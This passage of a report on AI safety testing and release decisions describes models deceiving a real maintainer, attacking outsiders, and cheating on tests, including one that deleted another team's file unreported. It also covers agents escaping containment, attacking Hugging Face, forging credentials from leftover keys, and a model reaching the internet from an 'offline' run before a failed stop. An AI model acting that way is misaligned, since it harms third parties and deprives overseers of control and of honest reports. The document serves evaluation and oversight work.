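Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although human programmers who use such assistants keep these files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid justification, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was to complete the task. They acknowledge that their evidence for the cause is indirect, since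 they had no details of the model's training.

To test whether the incident was a fluke, they built 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models on them. In each challenge, earlier attempts had failed, and attacking an outsider was one way to make progress.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
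| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5's zero is much more reassuring than GPT-5.5's, unless Opus 5.5 behaved well because it detected that it was being tested. Opus 5.5 never developed an attack. GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested an attack on an outsider, and mostly stopped because of practical difficulties, so it might go further where an attack is easier.

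### Models that recognise the test

That possibility is hard to rule out. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2 per cent of runs that it might be in an alignment test. When the investigators asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified this purpose 45 per cent of the time. The newer Anthropic models recognised the purpose much more often and attacked much less.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the lower attack rate. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit better alignment. Their caution is justified, because both explanations predict the same low rate. Repeating the same test would measure the rate more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right. Tests that the models don't recognise, or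 records of how they behave in ordinary use, could show this.

A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is, as may have happened when Anthropic recreated one of its hacking incidents. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10 per cent for the other models. Astra's attack rate of 32 per cent may be higher than it would be on a real network, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of the replays.

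Evaluators are advised to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 also said this when it was dealing with real people, so the belief does not reliably protect them. Good behaviour deserves much less weight when the model has recognised the test, since it may behave differently when it thinks nobody is checking.

### When testers of the same model disagree

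Tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much two testers' results can differ. In browsing and workplace tests, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions. In AISI's hacking scenarios, Astra attacked outsiders more than four times as often as Sol. A third tester, Apollo Research, found that Astra falsified data much less often than Sol but recognised substantially more often that it was being tested, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

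These results can all be right, since an agent that handles a customer's files carefully may still go too far on a difficult hacking task after several failures. None of them shows that Astra is generally better or worse behaved than Sol. A developer should ask which test is closest to the proposed use. AISI's scenarios, despite the problem of recognition, are probably closest for a model that security teams will run for days at a time, and OpenAI's are probably closest for an office assistant.

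A comparison is easier to defend if one tester runs every model on the same tasks. Gray Swan's tracker, launched on December 1, 2026, does this for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the tracker's cheating test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

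GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8 per cent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most often, in 62.8 per cent. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Opus 5.5 clearly did better on this test than Grok 4.7, but we can't tell with much confidence from these results whether it is better than Gemini 4 Neon.

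Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, and it pays for the public tests itself. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, a possible conflict of interest that it manages under a written policy. Its other tests suggest that the cheating score doesn't measure general safety. Google's newest models cheated more than the best OpenAI and Anthropic models, but were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection.

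Developers need to convert even the lowest benchmark score into an estimate of the risk in deployment before they can use it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives worked examples. In the simplest case, an agent that cheats in 0.8 per cent of runs and performs 100,000 similar tasks a day would cheat 800 times a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the agent can access. The true number could be much lower, because the estimate assumes that everyday tasks offer as many chances to cheat as Gray Swan's scenarios, which is unlikely.

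### Scores that overstate or understate ability

Successes also need checking, because a model can pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks with three versions of the instructions and audited all 1,518 records. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 per cent of tasks on average, but 37.1 per cent of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Without those passes, the success rate was 26.1 per cent, so a developer with a threshold of 40 per cent would have wrongly concluded from the unaudited results that the average model had crossed it.

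Explicit rules and a warning of automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still cheated on some tasks they passed, and four cheated more after a warning than before.

Earlier checks had found far less cheating. NIST reviewed records from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, and identified only three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a task using a solution found online and one in which o3 had. Kouremetis puts NIST's rate at 0.3 per cent of records. That figure isn't directly comparable with 37.1 per cent, because it is a share of all records, not just successful ones, and the models and conditions differed. Still, a developer can't assume from the lower figure that cheating is rare. AISI treats its own counts of cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. NIST advises evaluators to close loopholes in their tasks, state the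 rules clearly and share records where possible so that others can check them.

For a threshold decision, underestimating what a model can do is more dangerous than overestimating it. Weak elicitation is one cause of underestimates. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Opus 4.8 often reached the limit on text length before it finished, and Järviniemi and colleagues note that longer runs could have produced more attacks. The model's 8 per cent result therefore partly reflects the test set-up.

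A result can also go out of date when people give a model new tools or access. Some of the obstacles that stopped Mythos 5 were mundane, such as failing to obtain an email account. A customer might give an agent an email account when deploying it. AISI's result would still be correct for the agent it tested but would not apply to the customer's.

Some tests have become too easy for the best models. Anthropic has described Cybench, the test on which Campos and colleagues set their fictional threshold of 60 per cent, as "saturated", with Claude Opus 4.6 passing nearly every task. A score near the maximum can't show how far above the threshold a model is, or how much better its successor will be. Harder tests are also becoming saturated. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded at least once on nine of ten long hacking scenarios. Its average success rate was 59 per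 cent, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the average can still rise. But a developer that counted only the scenarios solved at least once would see an improvement of at most one from the next model, and might wrongly conclude that progress had slowed.

Testers rely on a model's written reasoning to detect many of these problems, including when the model cheats or recognizes that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this oversight possible are weakening. Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the July incident at all without the reasoning.

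### Is red-teaming only reassurance?

Critics have long suspected that companies red-team to reassure the public. The best-known version of this argument is *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024), by Michael Feffer, Anusha Sinha and colleagues. They found that exercises called red-teaming differed widely in their purpose, what they tested, who did the testing and what decisions followed. They accept that red-teaming can be useful, but object to presenting it as an answer to every risk when a company can call almost any test red-teaming.

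This criticism applies even when skilled people carry out the exercise well. Testers can thoroughly check whether a model helps with biological weapons without learning whether an agent will attack a stranger's software project. If the company then announces that it has "red-teamed" the model, readers may assume that it checked both.

One argument for red-teaming is that it finds faults that other methods miss. According to the legal news service Out-Law, AISI said after the July incident that it had never before seen "deception of this severity" aimed at a real person, unprompted, in the real world. Direct questions would probably not have revealed the deception, since Mythos 5 could answer correctly and still do the wrong thing. The incident is imperfect evidence for red-teaming, because AISI was testing hacking ability at the time and discovered the deception by accident, after it had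 affected a real maintainer. But the follow-up was deliberate and contained, and it showed that other companies' models had the same fault.

On balance, the critics are right about what companies can claim after a clean result, but this is no reason to do less testing. AISI's work was valuable because, unlike a press release that gives only the number of testers, it named the behaviour, published the rates for each model and listed the reasons to doubt them.

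### Claims that can support a threshold decision

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what someone claims, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. OpenAI lists claims about abilities, claims about safeguards, and comparisons of models under equivalent conditions. It also wants evaluators to explain how they checked for problems such as cheating and refusals that hide ability.

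| Claim | What can support it | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a dangerous ability | One success that testers have checked for cheating | How often attackers would succeed |
| The model is below a capability threshold | A score whose upper estimate stays below it, after more effort has stopped helping | That it will stay below with new tools or training |
| A safeguard has a weakness | One break that testers can repeat | How many other weaknesses there are |
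| A safeguard withstands a stated effort | Many hours by testers as skilled as the expected attackers | That it withstands more effort or new methods |
| The model behaves badly in some situations | Recorded actions, even if the model said it was in a simulation | The rate in ordinary use |
| The model behaves well in some situations | Varied tests that it shows little sign of recognising, plus records of real use | That it behaves well in other situations |
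| One model is safer than another | The same tests and conditions, with a difference larger than the uncertainty | That the ranking holds for other risks |

A developer should apply these limits to the exact wording of its threshold. Suppose the threshold is that an agent must not attack outsiders in more than 1 per cent of long hacking tasks, and the agent attacks in none of 1,000 varied runs. The upper bound on its attack rate is then about 0.3 per cent, so the agent seems to pass easily. But if its reasoning shows that it identified 900 of those runs as alignment tests, only 100 remain in which it gave no sign of knowing it was being tested. With no attacks in 100 runs, the upper bound is about 3 per cent, so the developer has not shown that the agent meets the threshold.

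## Deciding whether to go on

After the tests, someone has to compare the results with the threshold, decide whether the next stage may begin, and record the decision. In Manage 1.1, NIST asks organisations to determine whether an AI system achieves its purposes and whether its development or deployment should proceed. A team needs to answer these questions separately, because a model can achieve its purposes and still be too dangerous to release.

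Barrett and colleagues advise the developer of a general-purpose model to count other likely uses as part of the model's purpose. When the developer repeats their high-priority steps before a major stage, it should also consider what perverse behaviour the training objective might reward. For example, a coding agent rewarded for passing tests may learn to edit the tests.

If a risk is within the developer's tolerance, the developer may weigh it against other aims and should document the trade-off. Barrett and colleagues repeat NIST's advice to mitigate, transfer or avoid a risk that exceeds the tolerance. Transfer is a poor option for severe harm because an insurer can pay for the damage from a cyberattack, but the attack still happens. For this reason, Ziosi and colleagues do not count transfer as mitigation. A developer whose model is over the threshold should therefore reduce the risk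 or not go ahead.

### From a test result to a probability

The figures in this example are illustrative. Before testing, a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its model has crossed a capability threshold. Its test catches 80 per cent of crossings and raises a false alarm for 10 per cent of models that have not crossed. Out of 1,000 such models, the developer should expect these results:

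| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not crossed | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Of the 830 models with a clean result, 20 (2.4 per cent) have crossed the threshold. Of the 170 that set off an alarm, 80 (47 per cent) have. An alarm is therefore slightly more likely to be false than true, but it still makes a crossing almost five times as likely as it seemed before the test.

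Whether 2.4 per cent is low enough depends on what would happen if the developer were wrong. Suppose a delay to strengthen the safeguards costs $50 million and would prevent all the harm from a model that has crossed. On a simple comparison of costs, the developer should go on only if:

probability of crossing × expected harm < cost of delay

| Expected harm if a model over the threshold goes ahead | Break-even probability | Clean result (2.4%) | Alarm (47%) |
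|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 50% | Go on | Go on |
| $1 billion | 5% | Go on | Wait |
| $10 billion | 0.5% | Wait | Wait |

If the delay cost $500 million, the break-even probability for $10 billion of harm would rise to 5 per cent, and a clean result would be enough. A developer could therefore justify going on by exaggerating the cost of the delay.

This comparison also gives a dollar the company loses the same weight as a dollar of harm to other people. Under the British ALARP principle, the people responsible for a plant may stop reducing a risk only when the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the gain. If "grossly" meant ten times, the break-even probability for $1 billion of harm would fall from 5 to 0.5 per cent, and the developer would have to wait even after a clean result.

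The developer should check its unacceptable-risk threshold before comparing costs. Suppose its limit for an attack that kills 1,000 people is an added chance of 1 in 10,000 a year, and a model over the capability threshold would add 1 in 100. If a clean red-teaming result still leaves a 2.4 per cent chance that the model is over the capability threshold, the added risk is 2.4 per cent of 1 in 100, or 2.4 in 10,000 a year. This exceeds the limit, so the developer should not go on, whatever the delay costs.

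A safety margin can also change the decision, because the 2.4 per cent estimate relies on guesses. If the chance of crossing was 20 per cent before the test, and the test catches only 60 per cent of crossings, a clean result still leaves a 10 per cent chance of a crossing. A developer with a limit of 5 per cent would go on if it used its best estimates and wait if it used the worst plausible ones. It should use the worst plausible ones, because underestimating the risk would do more harm than overestimating it.

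More testing may be cheaper than a long delay. A second clean result from an equally good, independent test would lower the original 2.4 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. But if the model detects both tests and responds by underperforming, the second result adds almost no evidence.

### Who has to prove what

A developer can continue unless someone shows that the model is dangerous, or stop unless someone shows that it is safe. In the example, this choice matters more than the test result. If showing danger requires a probability above 50 per cent that the model has crossed the threshold, the developer continues even after an alarm, because the probability is then only 47 per cent. If showing safety requires 99 per cent confidence that the model has not crossed it, the developer stops even after a clean result, which leaves a 2.4 per cent chance that it has.

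NIST's sentence on ceasing applies when a system presents unacceptable risk, so it can be read as leaving the burden of proof with those who see a danger. The EU Code puts that burden on the developer, because signatories may proceed only after finding the risks acceptable. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, thought a company post on safety favoured the more permissive rule, tilting OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. In August 2026, OpenAI followed the stricter rule when it restricted work on Astra because it could not rule out a Critical rating.

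The best argument for the permissive rule is that nobody can prove a general-purpose model safe in every use. A developer that waited for proof would never release anything, and people would lose whatever good the models could do. However, the developer also designs and pays for the tests. It gains from weak tests if it may continue whenever they find nothing, but weak tests delay its launch if it must first show that the risk is acceptable.

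For catastrophic harm, the developer should therefore have to prove that the risk is acceptable, though not that it is zero. The permissive rule is reasonable for modest harms that the developer can notice quickly and reverse, such as clumsy legal summaries from a chatbot that users know is experimental.

### Safety cases

Engineers in other industries meet this burden with a safety case, the kind of structured argument that OpenAI is working towards for its training runs. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that readers assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. The developer writes the case, and someone else reviews it before it goes to the decision-maker.

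A test report lists results, while a safety case also has to explain why those results are enough. Here is a short illustrative case for a coding agent that a company wants to use internally:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | For the next three months, 200 engineers can use this agent at an added risk of catastrophe below 1 in 100,000 |
| Argument | To cause a catastrophe, the agent would have to get out of the company's network; it lacks the skill, and monitors would stop it |
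| Evidence | Hacking tests, attempts to defeat the monitors, records of an earlier model's use |
| Counter-evidence | The agent recognised some of the tests, and red-teamers attacked only one part of the monitoring |

The claim needs to state its limits, because the argument no longer applies if the company gives the agent to 5,000 engineers or keeps using it for a year. In their own sketch, Buhl and colleagues require a new case after training adds more than 10 per cent to the original computing power, or once better tools have improved the model by more than a year's expected progress. They treat a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million of an event that kills 1,000 people as unacceptable. This threshold, which they offer only as an illustration, is 1,000 times stricter than the 1 in 10,000 in the example above.

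Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, other industries concluded that following fixed design rules did not make companies think hard enough about their own systems. Safety cases spread to aviation, defence and, later, self-driving cars. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

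### A case under outside review

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The company reasoned that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and awareness of its own situation. It used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one.

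*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) presents the findings of six outside reviewers who spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They praise the company for publishing it but couldn't tell whether it had informed the decision to deploy Gemini or was only research. The case did not define "severe harm". It covered "internal deployment" without specifying whether that meant a few teams or Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

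The reviewers also looked for examples of severe harm without stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, faulty trading software sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Knight Capital is the weaker example because its loss falls short of the $1 billion the reviewers use to define severe harm. Both events were also accidents, while DeepMind's case seems to concern deliberate misbehaviour. But they show that one bad change by someone with privileged access can cause enormous damage before anyone reacts, so a misaligned model with the same access might not need to hide for long.

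This review took about four person-months and found problems in a document that the reviewers considered unusually clear. A decision-maker who has only a few days to read a safety case before deciding on a launch is unlikely to find as many.

### Have AI developers borrowed only the name?

Feakins and colleagues come from the safety engineering tradition and think AI researchers have left out much of what makes safety cases useful. Their main complaint is that much of the AI literature concentrates on whether a finished model is safe to deploy, while engineers in other industries begin the safety case at the start of development and keep it up to date until they retire the system. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, not merely because it didn't crash in testing.

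A safety case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision the company has already made. Feakins and colleagues also find technical mistakes, such as a claim about cyberattacks with no argument linking it to its evidence. They object to dividing the work into separate cases, such as one for pretraining. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, had raised that option while recommending safety cases to AI developers.

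The complaint about timing is right, because a developer that first writes down its argument after training can no longer choose different data or a safer design without starting again. OpenAI's proposal to require safety documentation before continuing a frontier reinforcement-learning run partly answers this complaint. Separate documents for separate stages seem less of a problem, provided each one builds on the last, since the developer makes a different decision at each stage.

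Feakins and colleagues' example also shows how hard it is to support the claim that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophe. The example examines two dangers, weapons and deception by the model. They mean it as an illustration, but a real case would also have to cover cyberattacks, theft of the weights and any danger nobody had thought of.

Safety engineering may not transfer fully to frontier models, even when developers do it properly. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that engineers usually assess a system's intended use in a defined environment. But people use frontier models for almost anything, and some of the most serious risks come from deliberate misuse.

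Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, goes further and opposes making safety cases the main way to slow AI development. Nobody yet knows how to argue convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so Westover expects reviewers to rely on loose judgement and approve models under commercial pressure. A rule about deployment would also miss other dangers, such as theft of the company's methods. These are good reasons not to rely on safety cases alone, but a developer still learns something useful when it can't write a convincing case, and under a strict burden of proof it should then stop.

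### Who decides

In safety engineering, the risk owner is the person who accepts a remaining risk. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this is the chief executive or someone the chief executive names. An internal Safety Advisory Group examines the safeguards and makes a recommendation. Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI's go/no-go protocol at 75 per cent but found no mention of a management risk committee.

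The framework makes clear that the chief executive is responsible, but the chief executive also answers for revenue and launch dates. The vetoes in OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines apply to training runs, while the framework gives the chief executive the final decision on deployment.

Banks and other regulated companies often divide responsibility for risk into "three lines of defence". At an AI developer, the first line would be the team that trains the model, which would manage the model's risks. The second would be a separate risk team, which would set the testing standards and challenge the results. The third would be internal auditors, who would check whether both teams had done their jobs and report to the board. The separation works only if the risk team's budget, pay and promotions don't depend on the people whose model it is assessing.

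Recent changes at OpenAI show how hard this is to judge from outside. In July 2026, Gizmodo reported that the company had put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a vice president who also heads alignment. She is therefore in charge of making models behave well and also oversees people who check whether they do. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that the company denied disbanding the team and said the leaders for each subject reported to its head of safety. Specialists can do good work inside other teams, but they need a way to reach the board without going through the executive whose launch they may delay.

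The board should approve the company's risk tolerance and hear serious disagreements, but it can't usefully review every checkpoint. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, the Safety and Security Committee that OpenAI announced in May 2024 included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and several technical leaders, who were partly overseeing their own work. Later that year, OpenAI made it an independent board committee with the power to delay a release. The September 2026 guidelines give such internal oversight bodies access to the safety documentation, according to the Chinese-language report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

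### Dissent and the right to stop

OpenAI's guidelines require a dissenting report on each safety argument. This makes dissent easier because the report's author doesn't have to volunteer criticism and risk seeming difficult. But an assigned critic may not know what a worried engineer on another team knows, so employees also need to be able to object without being asked.

In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote to its oversight bodies. Jasmine Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three deny leaking to the press and say they believe they stayed within their jobs when they worked with outside organisations. They warn that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is only their account, so it doesn't settle whether OpenAI had good reason to dismiss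 them. Their request for clear written rules on working with outsiders is sensible either way, because employees who can't tell what might get them fired have a reason to keep quiet.

Staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic fear that new internal models are becoming too powerful to use safely, and accuse managers of putting the AI race ahead of safety, according to Axios reporting relayed in The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*.

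California's SB 53 now bars frontier developers from punishing employees responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, and large developers must offer them an anonymous internal channel. This partly addresses a complaint from 2024, when whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements kept staff from airing safety concerns (Improve the News, *OpenAI Whistleblowers Allege NDAs Prevent Airing of Safety Concerns*). A company can extend the same protection to everyone, including contractors and engineers outside the safety team.

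A report to a regulator may take weeks to have any effect, so someone also has to be able to stop a training run at once. The engineer on duty should be able to do this without asking permission or proving that the danger is real. Restarting should require a recorded decision by more senior people. Mistaken stops are usually affordable. If a training run costs $200 million over 100 days, a false alarm that halts it for six hours costs about $500,000. A company that punishes an engineer for a false alarm will probably not get a warning the next time.

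### How decisions go wrong

Managers may reinterpret a threshold once they know the result. Suppose a company promised to stop if 30 per cent of novices could plan an attack with the model's help, and in testing 34 per cent succeed. Someone then suggests that the threshold was meant for novices without a science degree, of whom only 27 per cent succeeded. The new reading may be better, but nobody proposed it before the result was known. The company should judge this model by the original wording and save any revision for the next one.

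Setting the release date before making the decision does similar damage. After OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, a spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" on safety, while another representative acknowledged that it had compressed the review, according to an article carried by techyes. Both statements could be true, but reviewers with a deadline have less time to investigate odd results. The pressure has since grown. In July 2026, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said that release cycles had "come down greatly", Gizmodo reported. It is safer to announce a date only after the decision, or to plan from the start to launch without the riskiest features.

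Uncertainty can also disappear as test results pass up the company. For example, the testers write that they found no dangerous ability in the time they had. A manager shortens this to "no dangerous ability found", and the chief executive reads on a slide that the model is below the threshold. In the worked example, 2.4 per cent of models with a clean result have crossed the threshold, so the slide would be wrong about once in every 40 launches. The decision-maker should see the testers' own wording and the remaining probability that the model has crossed the threshold.

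### What to write down

Barrett and colleagues want the developer to record the risks that remain, as well as its options and reasons. They also suggest listing events that should trigger a reassessment, such as a safeguard that stops working. A record that guards against the failures above would hold at least the following:

- the exact model version, the stage or use it may enter, who will have access, and when the approval expires;
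- the wording of each threshold, the date the company set it, and every later change;
- the results, the worst plausible estimate, and any tests that the team dropped or didn't finish;
- the safety argument and the best evidence against it;
- each remaining risk, including those nobody can measure, and the name of the person who accepted it;
- the alternatives, such as a delay or a smaller release, with their estimated costs;
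- any launch date that the company had already set or promised;
- who recommended what, who disagreed, and the answer they received;
- the safeguards that must be working first, and the events that would reopen the decision.

The person who signs should also understand the argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes questions to check this. Decision-makers have to identify which claims they could remove from the safety case without changing their decision, and explain to a non-specialist, in one paragraph, what they don't fully grasp. They also have to describe what they might have misjudged if the decision proved unsafe six months later, and say what they would do if they had accepted a risk on the technical team's word and then found that the team hadn't understood it either. The record should include the answers in the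 decision-maker's own words, because a summary by the technical team would only show that the team understood.

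## Stopping training or deployment safely

Stopping training or deployment badly can itself cause harm. Two subcategories of the AI RMF explain most of what NIST means by ceasing "in a safe manner". Under Manage 2.4, an organisation needs mechanisms for overriding, disengaging or deactivating a system whose behaviour or results don't fit its intended use, and the people responsible must know what to do. Under Govern 1.7, it needs procedures for retiring a system without creating new risks or making itself less trustworthy. Both subcategories are voluntary and set no time limit.

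NIST's Generative AI Profile suggests writing down the criteria for deactivating a system, reviewing them regularly, and having a procedure for escalating any incident that meets them. It also suggests having a plan for telling people why the system is going offline and what they can use instead.

A developer can usually stop a training run first and investigate afterwards, because nobody outside the company depends on a half-trained model. Stopping a deployed model takes more care, because customers may be relying on it.

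### Steps for stopping a training run

A complete stop has nine steps:

1. Detect the problem and alert someone.
2. Stop the model from generating anything more, and end any programs it has started.
3. Cut the affected machines off from the internet and from the rest of the company's network.
4. Cancel the passwords, keys and accounts that the model used or could have seen.
5. Lock the weights and checkpoints so that nobody can copy them or resume the run.
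6. Copy the logs to storage that neither the model nor the training team can alter.
7. Tell the organisations that the model affected.
8. Find the cause, and search other runs for the same behaviour.
9. Restart only after meeting written conditions.

The first steps should happen within minutes, and waiting for a convenient moment rarely saves much. A $200 million training run that lasts 100 days costs about $83,000 an hour. If the developer saves a checkpoint every two hours, a sudden stop loses an hour of work on average.

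Stopping a model's output does not cancel accounts the model has opened or remove keys it has copied. During the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents gained administrator-level access to part of the company's own cloud infrastructure. In a separate test that day, another model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A developer that stops one group of agents without cancelling their accounts and removing their keys may leave access that the next group can use.

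Shutting a machine down quickly can destroy evidence, because switching it off erases its memory. It is usually better to isolate the machine, copy its memory and then shut it down. If the isolation might not hold, the developer should shut the machine down at once, even though the evidence in memory will be lost. The developer should also keep the checkpoints from the bad run, under tight security, because investigators may need to run the model again to learn why it misbehaved.

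Developers can easily put off telling those affected by an incident while they are still investigating it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian portal for Medicare statistics, but the authorities only heard about it in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patient records, but the delay kept the Australian authorities from checking for themselves for about three months. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report.

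### The July attack and the first pause

On July 8, OpenAI began experiments with ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws on its own. It launched tens of thousands of agents running several models and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation that investigated the incident, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 attacked Hugging Face. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had been set an impossible task by mistake. They saw Hugging Face as a possible source of models and data for completing the test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

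Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI discovered the attack on July 20 and moved to shut it down. The discovery came 12 days after the experiments began. Axios reports that there were warning signs weeks before the breach.

Spot checks could easily have missed the attack. If OpenAI ran 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were 3.5 per cent of them. Someone who read the records of 20 agents chosen at random would have had about a 49 per cent chance (0.965²⁰) of seeing no attacker at all. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement-learning runs, and had not covered all training and inference with tools. (Inference means running a model to produce output.)

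In response, OpenAI immediately paused frontier-model inference in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way to execute code, then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed more changes.

In late July, OpenAI began the second part, the two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy. During the pause, it tested its research environments and extended its monitoring. The largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended, as did many workloads involving Astra, which OpenAI by then suspected had reached its Critical cyber threshold. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secure environments first, which is sensible because the results can help it decide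 whether to restart the rest.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had halted aspects of AI development over safety concerns. The company said the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face", although the attack had made them more urgent. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research", which suggests the changes were substantial. But it announced the pause on August 18, after it had ended, so outsiders could not observe what had stopped or question the conditions for resuming.

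### The stop that failed on September 20

About a month later, a research model was training in an environment that OpenAI believed was offline. Its task was to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. The model found a gap in the network restrictions and got a reply from a public chatbot. Zinner (2026) reports in *What Would It Take to Restart?* that the model then sent 18 more questions, 14 of which contained clues about the author. Most of the replies were unhelpful, and the model never identified the author.

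According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the model first got an answer from outside, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. OpenAI wrote that this led "to confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

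Under a procedure OpenAI had already described in August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers the highest-priority alert. The teams on call are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the September alert was in that category, the run should have ended about two hours earlier, even without the automatic stop. The staff member who acknowledged the alert apparently saw that the run was still going and couldn't tell whether it was supposed to be. A rule that treated a run continuing after such an alert as a second failure would have removed that doubt.

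The company also knew that its shutdown procedures needed work. In an August statement quoted by Zinner, it said it was building towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" and clearer rules on who could stop a run or approve a restart, but it had not finished when the September failure happened.

OpenAI's safety case for the experiment assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. In this run the model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. But a review of the logs found other attempts that the monitor had underrated, sometimes because it treated a useless reply as proof that the model had failed to get out. Zinner points out that the public summary of the safety case covers prevention and detection but not what happens after detection.

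That third part affects the risk more than it may seem to. For an illustration, suppose containment fails in 5 per cent of runs, monitoring detects 95 per cent of failures, and the stop works 95 per cent of the time. The chance that a run gets out and keeps going is:

0.05 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.5 per cent

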